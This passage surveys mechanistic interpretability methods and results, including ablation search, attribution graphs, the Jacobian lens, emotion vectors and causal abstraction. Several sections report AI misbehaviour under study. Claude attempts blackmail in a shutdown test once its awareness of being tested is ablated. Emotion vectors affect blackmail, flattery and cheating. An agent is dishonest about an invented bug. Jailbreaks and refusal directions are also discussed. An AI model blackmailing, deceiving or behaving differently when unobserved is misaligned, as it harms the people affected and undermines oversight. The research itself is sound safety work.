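Researchers have to intervene on neurons to find out how they combine, and a large model has far more possible interventions than anyone could run. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so a 100-token prompt produces about 46 million activations. At 1,000 runs per second, ablating each activation alone would take about 13 hours, and ablating every pair, of which there are about 10¹⁵, would take more than 30,000 years. These figures cover only one prompt and exclude attention heads, learned features and the choice of replacement value.

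Testing activations one at a time can miss causes because their effects aren't always additive. In the earlier example, two attention heads can each signal a plural subject, so ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the logit difference by 6. If three components can replace one another, even testing every pair would miss their effect, and there are more than 10²² ways to choose three activations.

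Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, ran into this problem with Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from copying a name from earlier in the prompt, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of its attention heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally compensate, as in the self-repair described earlier.

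Researchers can shorten the search by patching large groups of activations first. If a single activation caused the whole effect, repeatedly halving the set of candidates would find it in about 26 rounds. But if one neuron in a group adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3, the group appears to have no effect, so this search would discard both neurons.

### Estimating effects from gradients

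Gradients offer a much cheaper shortcut. The gradient of the logit difference d with respect to an activation h is the rate at which d changes when h changes slightly. Backpropagation computes this rate for every activation in one backward pass through the model. The estimated effect of the difference between an original prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x′ is then

estimated effect = (h(x) − h(x′)) × ∂d/∂h

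For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 on one prompt and 3 on the other, and d rises by 0.4 per unit, the estimate is 0.8. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to calculate this estimate for each of the 46 million activations.

The estimate is exact only if d changes at a constant rate between the two values. Suppose the signals A and B from the two backup heads are both 1 on the plural prompt and 0 on the singular one, and

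d = 6 × min(A + B, 1) − 2

On the plural prompt, A + B is 2, but d stops rising once A + B reaches 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are both estimates, even though the two heads together account for the entire difference of 6.

Integrated gradients handles this case correctly. If both heads move together from their singular to their plural values, d rises at a rate of 6 per unit of each head for the first half of the path and then stays flat. The average gradient is 3, so each head gets a score of 3, and the scores add up to the correct total. The method needs one backward pass for each step along the path. Arora and colleagues used ten steps to find neuron circuits.

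RelP needs only one because its multipliers are fixed. In the example, the minimum turns 2 into 1, so the multiplier is ½ and each head again gets a score of 3. In Llama, the multipliers include the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient of each. Otherwise, each factor in 2 × 3 would get a score of 6, for a total of 12.

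These multipliers can be wrong for the other prompt. If A and B were ½ on the singular prompt, d would be 4 on both prompts, but RelP would still give each head a score of 1.5. The simple formula has similar problems in practice. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post about experiments on neurons, reports that the formula is good for choosing candidates but overestimates effects at larger scales.

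The scores also don't show how components work together. If the model needed both heads, instead of either one, integrated gradients would still score them 3 and 3. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to ablate the heads separately and together. Gradients make this practical by shortening the list of components to test, since 200 candidate neurons form only 19,900 pairs. However, the shorter list may omit an important component that the gradient missed.

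### Attribution graphs

A list of scores also leaves out how one component influences another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs to show these influences. They first built a replacement model, in which features from a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP neurons. For an 18-layer research model, they trained 10 million features. They tested the replacement on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, and its most probable next token matched the original's on half of them.

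They then adjust the replacement model for each prompt, because errors build up from layer to layer. They add error nodes that supply the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's, and they freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values from the original run. The adjusted model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. This is no evidence that the features are right, because the match would be just as exact if the features were useless and the error nodes supplied everything.

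With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, error nodes and earlier features, and these contributions are the edges of the graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves a graph that explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

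In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG". When the researchers inhibited the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the original model, features that promote words beginning with "DA" became less active, as the graph predicted.

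Such clear results are not typical. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes can hide the explanation entirely. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. This is a serious weakness for safety research, which often concerns unusual prompts.

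Freezing attention hides other causes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The original graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally", but not to whatever made the attention heads select that word. Kamath and colleagues later filled in this step. The score that determines how much one position attends to another depends on a product of the two positions' vectors, so the researchers could divide it into contributions from pairs of features. Here, much of the score came from features for the names of aunts and uncles. When they removed these features from the input that the heads use to select a position, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

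With this extension, the number of combinations becomes a problem again. Between features several layers apart, information can pass through any head in each layer or bypass them all. In a model with 32 heads per layer, there are 33⁵ routes through five layers, or about 39 million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, influences through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which may tie the results more closely to the particular prompt. Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to use fewer attention connections. Afterwards, 3.4 times fewer heads were needed to account for 90 per cent of the attribution, but any explanation applies to the retrained model.

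Transcoders have improved as well, though recent gains are modest. Researchers measure progress with the replacement score, the share of influence from prompt to output that travels through features without passing through an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers while keeping the total fixed. This raised the score by an average of 0.04 over 100 prompts, compared with a fixed number per layer. The paper calls this a substantial evaluation because each prompt requires attribution for every active feature at every token position.

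### One graph explains one prompt

Each attribution graph describes a single prompt, because its error nodes and attention patterns come from one run. It can suggest why the model predicted "are" after "The parents", but it doesn't show what controls verb agreement in general. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. A researcher who studied one of these prompts could therefore find real causes of "during" and still miss the features that produce it on the others.

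Researchers can group similar features by hand and look for the same groups in other graphs, but what counts as similar is partly a matter of judgement. They can also examine the fixed connections between features, as with the two "green" latents. Many of these connections never matter, because they link features that are never active together. Giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together removes many of the irrelevant ones, but it also hides cases in which one feature keeps another inactive.

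Even for its own prompt, a graph needs to be tested on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of ablating the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and the adjusted replacement. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of influence are the least certain part of a graph.

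### Larger models use more neurons per token

Larger models also have more computation to explain. In November 2026, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, the figure from the earlier test of a single model.

The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 per cent, so larger models are sparser by this measure. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many per token. The number needed also rose with model size in the three other families of dense models, which compute all their neurons on every token.

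| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The increase is even larger in a search for joint effects. In Gemma 3, the number of possible pairs among the neurons needed for one token rises with model size from about 100 million to about 41 billion.

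The Gemma 3 figures cover all the neurons the model needs to predict ordinary text, not just those behind any one behaviour. About 200 neurons were enough to control verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, because that test left in place everything the sentences had in common. The comparison may also be somewhat stricter for large models, because they usually have a lower loss to begin with, which makes 2.9 per cent a smaller absolute allowance.

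A good explanation would leave out most of these neurons, but only with some assurance that they don't matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing from renormalisation, a set of techniques that physicists use to describe a system at coarser scales. The aim is a simpler description with a limit on how much the omitted details could change the result. So far this is a research agenda, and nobody has such a guarantee for a large language model.

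### Behaviours that unfold over long outputs

All these methods explain one token at a time, but a behaviour such as abandoning a refusal can develop over hundreds of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B computes about 500 million neuron activations for a 100-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

Internal causes can also act through the text the model writes. Suppose a neuron makes a model begin its answer with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". Ablating it may change the whole answer, even if the neuron has no direct effect on later words. A researcher can keep the original words fixed and measure the neuron's direct effect on later words, or let the model write a new answer and include the effect of the changed words. These measurements can differ greatly, and if the model samples its words at random, the second requires averaging over many answers.

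*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) estimates how much each generated token depends on every earlier one, then follows these influences back to the prompt. This shows which words mattered, but not which internal vectors carried their influence. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks inside the model by building a separate graph of transcoder features for each step of written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) saves effort by tracing only selected tokens and building a graph for each sentence.

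The turn-averaged autoencoders described earlier make longer stretches of text manageable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applied them to a 14-turn conversation in which a model refused, then complied, then produced degenerate text. The resulting graph linked the final output to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. This account is plausible, but the researchers selected the main connections by hand, and an average over a turn can't show which word mattered.

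### What AI research agents contribute

Researchers' time also limits the search. Grouping and labelling the features in one attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). They gave this job to GPT-5 mini, which worked from short descriptions of the features and cost about 5 cents for a small graph or 60 cents for a larger one. In 97 of 100 two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found a group for the unstated step, here Texas. Suppressing these groups in the model being studied made the correct answers less probable.

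Automated labelling lets researchers look for behaviours that nobody has thought to test. Patel and colleagues used an automated system to label graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and another language model to choose 10 for human review. Two were interesting. In one, a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers before the model had mentioned water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". But the system groups features without using the connections between them, so it automates the labelling more than the causal analysis. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

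*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of causal information by grouping neurons according to which prompt tokens contribute to their activations and which output tokens they affect. This matters because, after the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were less and less sufficient to explain why a neuron activated. For the question about Dallas, automatic descriptions of the groups predicted their effects on the output better than human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the descriptions and 0.65 for the labels. ADAG also found groups that researchers could use to steer a model's response to a jailbreak for harmful medical advice. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

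Agents can also design and run the experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 circuits in small transformers built to carry out known algorithms. The agent examined each component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening. The best version assigned 79 per cent of components to the right one of five categories, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common category. The agent's written descriptions were less reliable, scoring no higher than 0.59 out of 1 in any version. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed or left the question unresolved.

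These circuits had two components on average, and the agent was told which ones to explain, so the results provide little evidence about how well it would search through millions of activations. In a larger case, a version of the agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components of a known circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B.

Success on known circuits is hard to interpret, because an agent may remember the published answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues found signs of this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses. The agent's explanations often matched those of the experts, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own. The published answers were also sometimes wrong. One attention head in Pythia-160M was labelled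 a "previous-token head", but across 150 sampled texts it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose testing whether components with similar descriptions can replace one another in the model, which doesn't rely on human explanations.

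## Behaviours tied to internal vectors in large models

Despite the size of the search, researchers have linked some behaviours of large commercial models to particular vectors. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They looked for vectors that make the model more likely to output a particular word, and found that these vectors also carry steps of reasoning that never appear in the model's output.

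### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and token position shifts the final layer's residual stream at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect for very small changes. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Each layer has its own J. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this matrix in place of all the later layers:

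lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of UJ is a J-lens vector, a direction that makes one token more likely, now or later in the text.

Averaging favours directions that have the same effect in many contexts. A direction that raises the logit of "spider" by 0.1 on every prompt has an average effect of 0.1, while one that raises it by 10 on only one prompt in 1,000, with no effect on the others, has an average effect of 0.01. But the lens would miss a direction that raises the logit on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, because its average effect is zero.

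An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the unembedding matrix directly to an earlier layer. This works well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026) compared the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens's top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

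### Swapping an unspoken step

To test whether a model uses these vectors, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. They then exchanged the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant". If V contains the two vectors as columns, and c holds the activation's coordinates along them, the edit is

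h′ = h + V(swapped c − c)

For example, if the vectors are perpendicular and c is (5, 1), the edit changes c to (1, 5) and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5, using 50 questions of this kind and a random replacement from the same category. The same vector could also serve different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent in the model's answers. But across 16 such tasks, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

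The J-lens method selects vectors for their effect on what a model says, so it isn't surprising that they have one. But the vector for "ant" is selected for making the model say "ant", and the swap made it say "6". The vector for "ant" may already contain some of the vector for "6". If so, swapping the answers directly should start to work at the same depth as swapping the animals, but Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers.

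They also checked whether other parts of the activation would work as well, which required defining the part that the J-lens covers. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted sums of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. They therefore defined the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum, and it accounts for less than 10 per cent of the activation's variance.

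For each unspoken concept, they built a vector without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder, and repeated the swap on 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Trials with the expected new answer, % |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60 |
| J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61 |
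| Remainder | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6 |

The J-space part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly because later layers turned it back into J-space activity. These results are much stronger evidence than a successful swap alone, because they include a test of another route from the same concept to the answer.

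### Abilities that survive without the J-space

The J-space is involved in only some of what the model does with a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during both tasks, so even a J-lens reading can show a concept that the model isn't using for the task.

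In another test, Claude had to continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

For a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from saying its answer.

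| Almost unaffected | Well below the unedited Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with free answers |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Two-step factual questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies and decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

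Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But most of the tasks in the left column ask the model to choose among a few options or copy from a text, while those in the right column require it to produce an answer itself. The ablation did not spare words the model would need later, so it may have damaged the model's ability to produce them. Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The model still wrote fluent text, and it did much better on maths problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately.

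Gurnee and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When they ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", Claude mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

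This suggests that recognising the test was one reason for the good behaviour, though not the main one, since Claude still declined in most runs. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited reviews of the work, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that the ablation may just stop the model from writing words like "test", and that their absence may then change what it writes next. The ablation would still have a causal effect on behaviour, but partly through the text rather than through a silent assessment.

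A training experiment gives more direct evidence about silent use. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. When they tested it without interruptions on tasks where an agent had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score was 0.07, compared with 0.25 before the training, on a scale where 1 is worst. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second benchmark, the ablation reduced the gap between the two models only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than these vectors.

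### Limits and replications

The lens has one vector per token, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but not the single concept of a prompt injection. It also lists words without showing how they relate. Some readings make no sense, and those in the first third of the model are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what brings a concept into the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will need it. They warn against relying on the lens to detect bad intentions, because a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space.

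Nanda considers the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results overwhelming and reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, though the detailed results were mixed. Experiments on multilingual prompts worked, but swaps had a weak effect on which item the model named from a category. In two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept never did better than swapping the answer, so the experiment could not rule out that swapping in "France" works only because "France" resembles "Paris". Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

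Nanda's team failed to reproduce two other results, on poetry and arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues had found a planned rhyme in the lens before Claude wrote it, and swapping "fight" for "light" changed the end of a line from "coming fight" to "morning light". They had also seen 21, 42 and 49 appear in that order as a model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Nanda's team suggests that its own errors or the weaker model could explain the failures. Nanda had found these results among the most convincing in the original paper, so independent support is weakest for some of its most important evidence. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports another failure, on a much older and smaller model.

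Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens after puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Subtracting their vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but ablating them had little effect. This preliminary result shows that subtracting the vectors can disrupt these behaviours, but not that the model needs the vectors to produce them.

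### Effects from outside the J-space

Keeping lines the same length already shows that activity outside the J-space can control behaviour. *Models are blind outside the J-space*, a post about experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, separately tested the parts of a concept's vector inside and outside the J-space. It used the method of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers add a concept's vector to the activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The model named the concept in 80 per cent of trials when the J-space part was added, and never when the remainder was added. On neutral text, however, adding the remainder raised the log-probability of the concept's word by at least 13.7 on average. An increase of 13.7 multiplies a probability by about 900,000.

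The result depends heavily on where the post drew the boundary of the J-space. It first counted the 200 strongest J-lens directions as the J-space. With 16 concepts, the model then named the remainder half the time and never named the J-space part, the opposite of the final result. The post tried other cut-offs and settled on 2,000 directions, which gave the clearest separation. This definition also differs from the original, which allows only a few active vectors at a time.

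The large effect on the concept's own word is odd, because the J-lens is supposed to capture the directions that make a model output a word. The remainder may still contain some of those directions, or later layers may convert it into J-space activity. Holding the J-space coordinates fixed, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Refusal directions and emotion vectors

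Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that chat models' refusals of harmful requests depend heavily on a single direction in the residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that several different directions can control refusal.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. For each set of stories, the researchers averaged the model's residual-stream activations, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activations vary on neutral text.

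The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how active the vectors were. They represented whichever emotion was relevant at the current point in the text, rather than how any one character felt throughout.

To test for an effect on behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from helping people to defrauding them, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

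They then scaled each vector to half the typical length of the residual-stream vector and added it, one vector at a time, to the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time would win about 77 per cent of its comparisons with "blissful" added and about 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

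Vectors added at the same strength had opposite effects, which the disruption that any large vector could cause would not explain by itself. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activation and Claude's preferences predicted the effect of adding the vector (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors' content matters, but weaker evidence for 35 separate causes, because a single bad-to-good direction shared by all the vectors could produce the same pattern. Adding the "hostile" vector might also change how the model interprets an activity, not just how much it favours it.

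Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect how often Claude attempts blackmail, flatters users or cheats on tasks. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* looks for the components that produce such signals. It uses texts without emotion words so that differences in activations can't come from the vocabulary.

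### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences instead of single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method, which uses two modified language models. The first turns an activation into a written explanation, and the second turns the explanation back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. According to Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the activations come from about two thirds of the way through the model being explained, and both modified models start with supervised training on a summarising task.

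A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that its statements are true. If the first model always writes "cat" when an activation is about taxes, and the second model learns the same code, the reconstruction can be perfect. Training starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as normal autoencoders, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

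Injecting a chosen concept is a better test of the text because the right answer is known in advance. In the Llama experiments described above, the autoencoder's text named all 24 concepts injected at full strength. At a lower strength it named them 46 per cent of the time, and it never named them when nothing had been injected. It also named concepts from the part outside the J-space, which the model did not report. But it sometimes included made-up details, such as a reference to Batman, and it did not give the number of characters in a line, which the J-lens can show.

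The explanations can also point investigators towards a model's hidden behaviour, even if individual statements need checking. According to the original paper's abstract, AI agents equipped with the autoencoders did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

### How far each case goes

Adding a large enough vector will usually change a model's output somehow, so it is more informative to compare experiments by what else they show. Natural language autoencoders provide the least evidence about causes. Their explanations can suggest which concept to test, but accurate reconstruction is evidence only of association. The refusal results provide stronger evidence because they identify a direction that models depend on, though other directions were found later, so it is not the only possible cause.

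In the emotion experiments, activity in the unedited model predicted both the sign and the relative size of the steering effects. However, the preference test only added vectors, so it did not show how much of Claude's usual preference would remain if those vectors were removed.

The J-lens experiments on two-step questions go furthest towards a causal explanation. They tested a prediction of a specific new answer, compared the J-space part of a concept with the rest, and blocked the route by which the rest might have worked. But the swap failed in 30 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5, and the replication on Qwen did not separate the intermediate concept from the answer. The experiments also do not identify which components write "spider" into the residual stream or which ones turn it into "8".

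## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

The spider experiment tested one unstated step of a calculation, and causal abstraction extends this kind of test to a whole algorithm. Researchers change a variable in a simple algorithm, change the matching part of the network, and check whether both give the same answer. If the answers agree for every change, the algorithm accurately describes the network at a higher level, much as a program can describe what a computer does without mentioning transistors.

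### Swapping a value in both

The standard example, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, work through in detail, is a task with four objects. The correct answer is

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The output is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (e₁) and whether the second pair matches (e₂), then compares e₁ with e₂.

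An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another input, the source. With (3, 3, 1, 2) as the base and (2, 3, 1, 1) as the source, swapping e₁ has this effect:

| | e₁ | e₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True | False | False |
| Source | False | True | False |
| Base with e₁ from the source | False | False | True |

The algorithm's new output differs from its output on either input, so a network can't match it by producing one of its own earlier outputs again.

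Suppose a network computes u = |x₁ − x₂| and v = |x₃ − x₄|, and answers True if both are zero or neither is. On the base, u is 0 and v is 1. On the source, u is 1 and v is 0. Copying u from the source into the base run makes both values 1, so the network answers True, as the algorithm would. Now suppose a second network gives the same answers as the first on every input, but the neuron we test already holds the finished answer. Copying that neuron's value from the source makes the second network answer False, so it fails the test. Only the intervention reveals this difference, because the networks' answers are otherwise identical.

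To run such a test, one needs an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and translates the group's activations into the variable's values. In the first network, u is aligned with e₁, where 0 means True and any other value means False. An alignment can also leave some neurons out. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

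translate(network after intervention i) = algorithm after translate(i)

The alignment is the part of the explanation that specifies where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show this.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If each pair matches half the time, the second network above scores 50 per cent, no better than chance. Geiger and colleagues also built a network by hand to carry out the algorithm on three shapes. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and the network matched the algorithm on all of them.

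### Distributed alignment search

A trained network may not keep u and v in separate neurons. If one neuron holds u + v and another holds u − v, swapping either neuron's value changes both u and v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for new coordinates that keep the variables separate. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the method as learning an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activation, and aligning a variable with k of the rotated coordinates.

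For each training example, the researcher runs the network on the base and the source and rotates both activations. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the result is rotated back:

h′ = R⁻¹[first k entries of R h(source), remaining entries of R h(base)]

The rest of the network then computes an answer from h′. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the algorithm's answer more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. With k = 1, the edit is the same as patching along a single direction. Finally, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training.

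The rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function that matches parts of the activations to variables in the algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this map to be a rotation, or even linear. Geiger and colleagues consider this freedom a strength of their theory, because assuming linear representations could rule out structures that a network really uses. However, it also has a serious drawback.

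### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, it can match a network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem needs five assumptions, all fairly plausible for language models.

| Assumption | Why it is plausible |
|---|---|
| One could number all the possible inputs. | Every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary. |
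| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. | This is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if numbers have unlimited precision. |
| At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it. | Exceptions are possible in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice. |
| The network has room for each variable, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer. | Language models are far larger than most proposed algorithms. |
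| The network solves the task. | Researchers seldom try to explain how a network does something it can't do. |

The proof builds a lookup table into the alignment map. Suppose the base is input number 17 and the source is input number 42. Each input has a distinct activation, so the map can set every new coordinate to the input's number. With two coordinates, the base becomes (17, 17) and the source becomes (42, 42). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (42, 17).

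No input produces (42, 17), so the map can turn it back into almost any activation. The proof uses one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give with e₁ from input 42 and everything else from input 17. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Small changes to it leave the answer unchanged, so infinitely many activations would work, and each combination can have a different one, which keeps the map invertible. If the base and source are the same input, the code is (17, 17), which the map turns back into the original activation, and the network answers correctly by the fifth assumption. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

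The map carries out the entire algorithm, and the network only has to output the answer. Checking for unnatural activations might not reveal this, because the chosen activation can be extremely close to one that the network produces for another input with the same answer.

### Matches in networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, whose size they could vary. They first tested it on the equality task, using small networks with three hidden layers. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers with the more flexible map, but fell sharply in the third layer with rotations. Whether the two equalities appeared to be represented in the third layer therefore depended on the choice of map.

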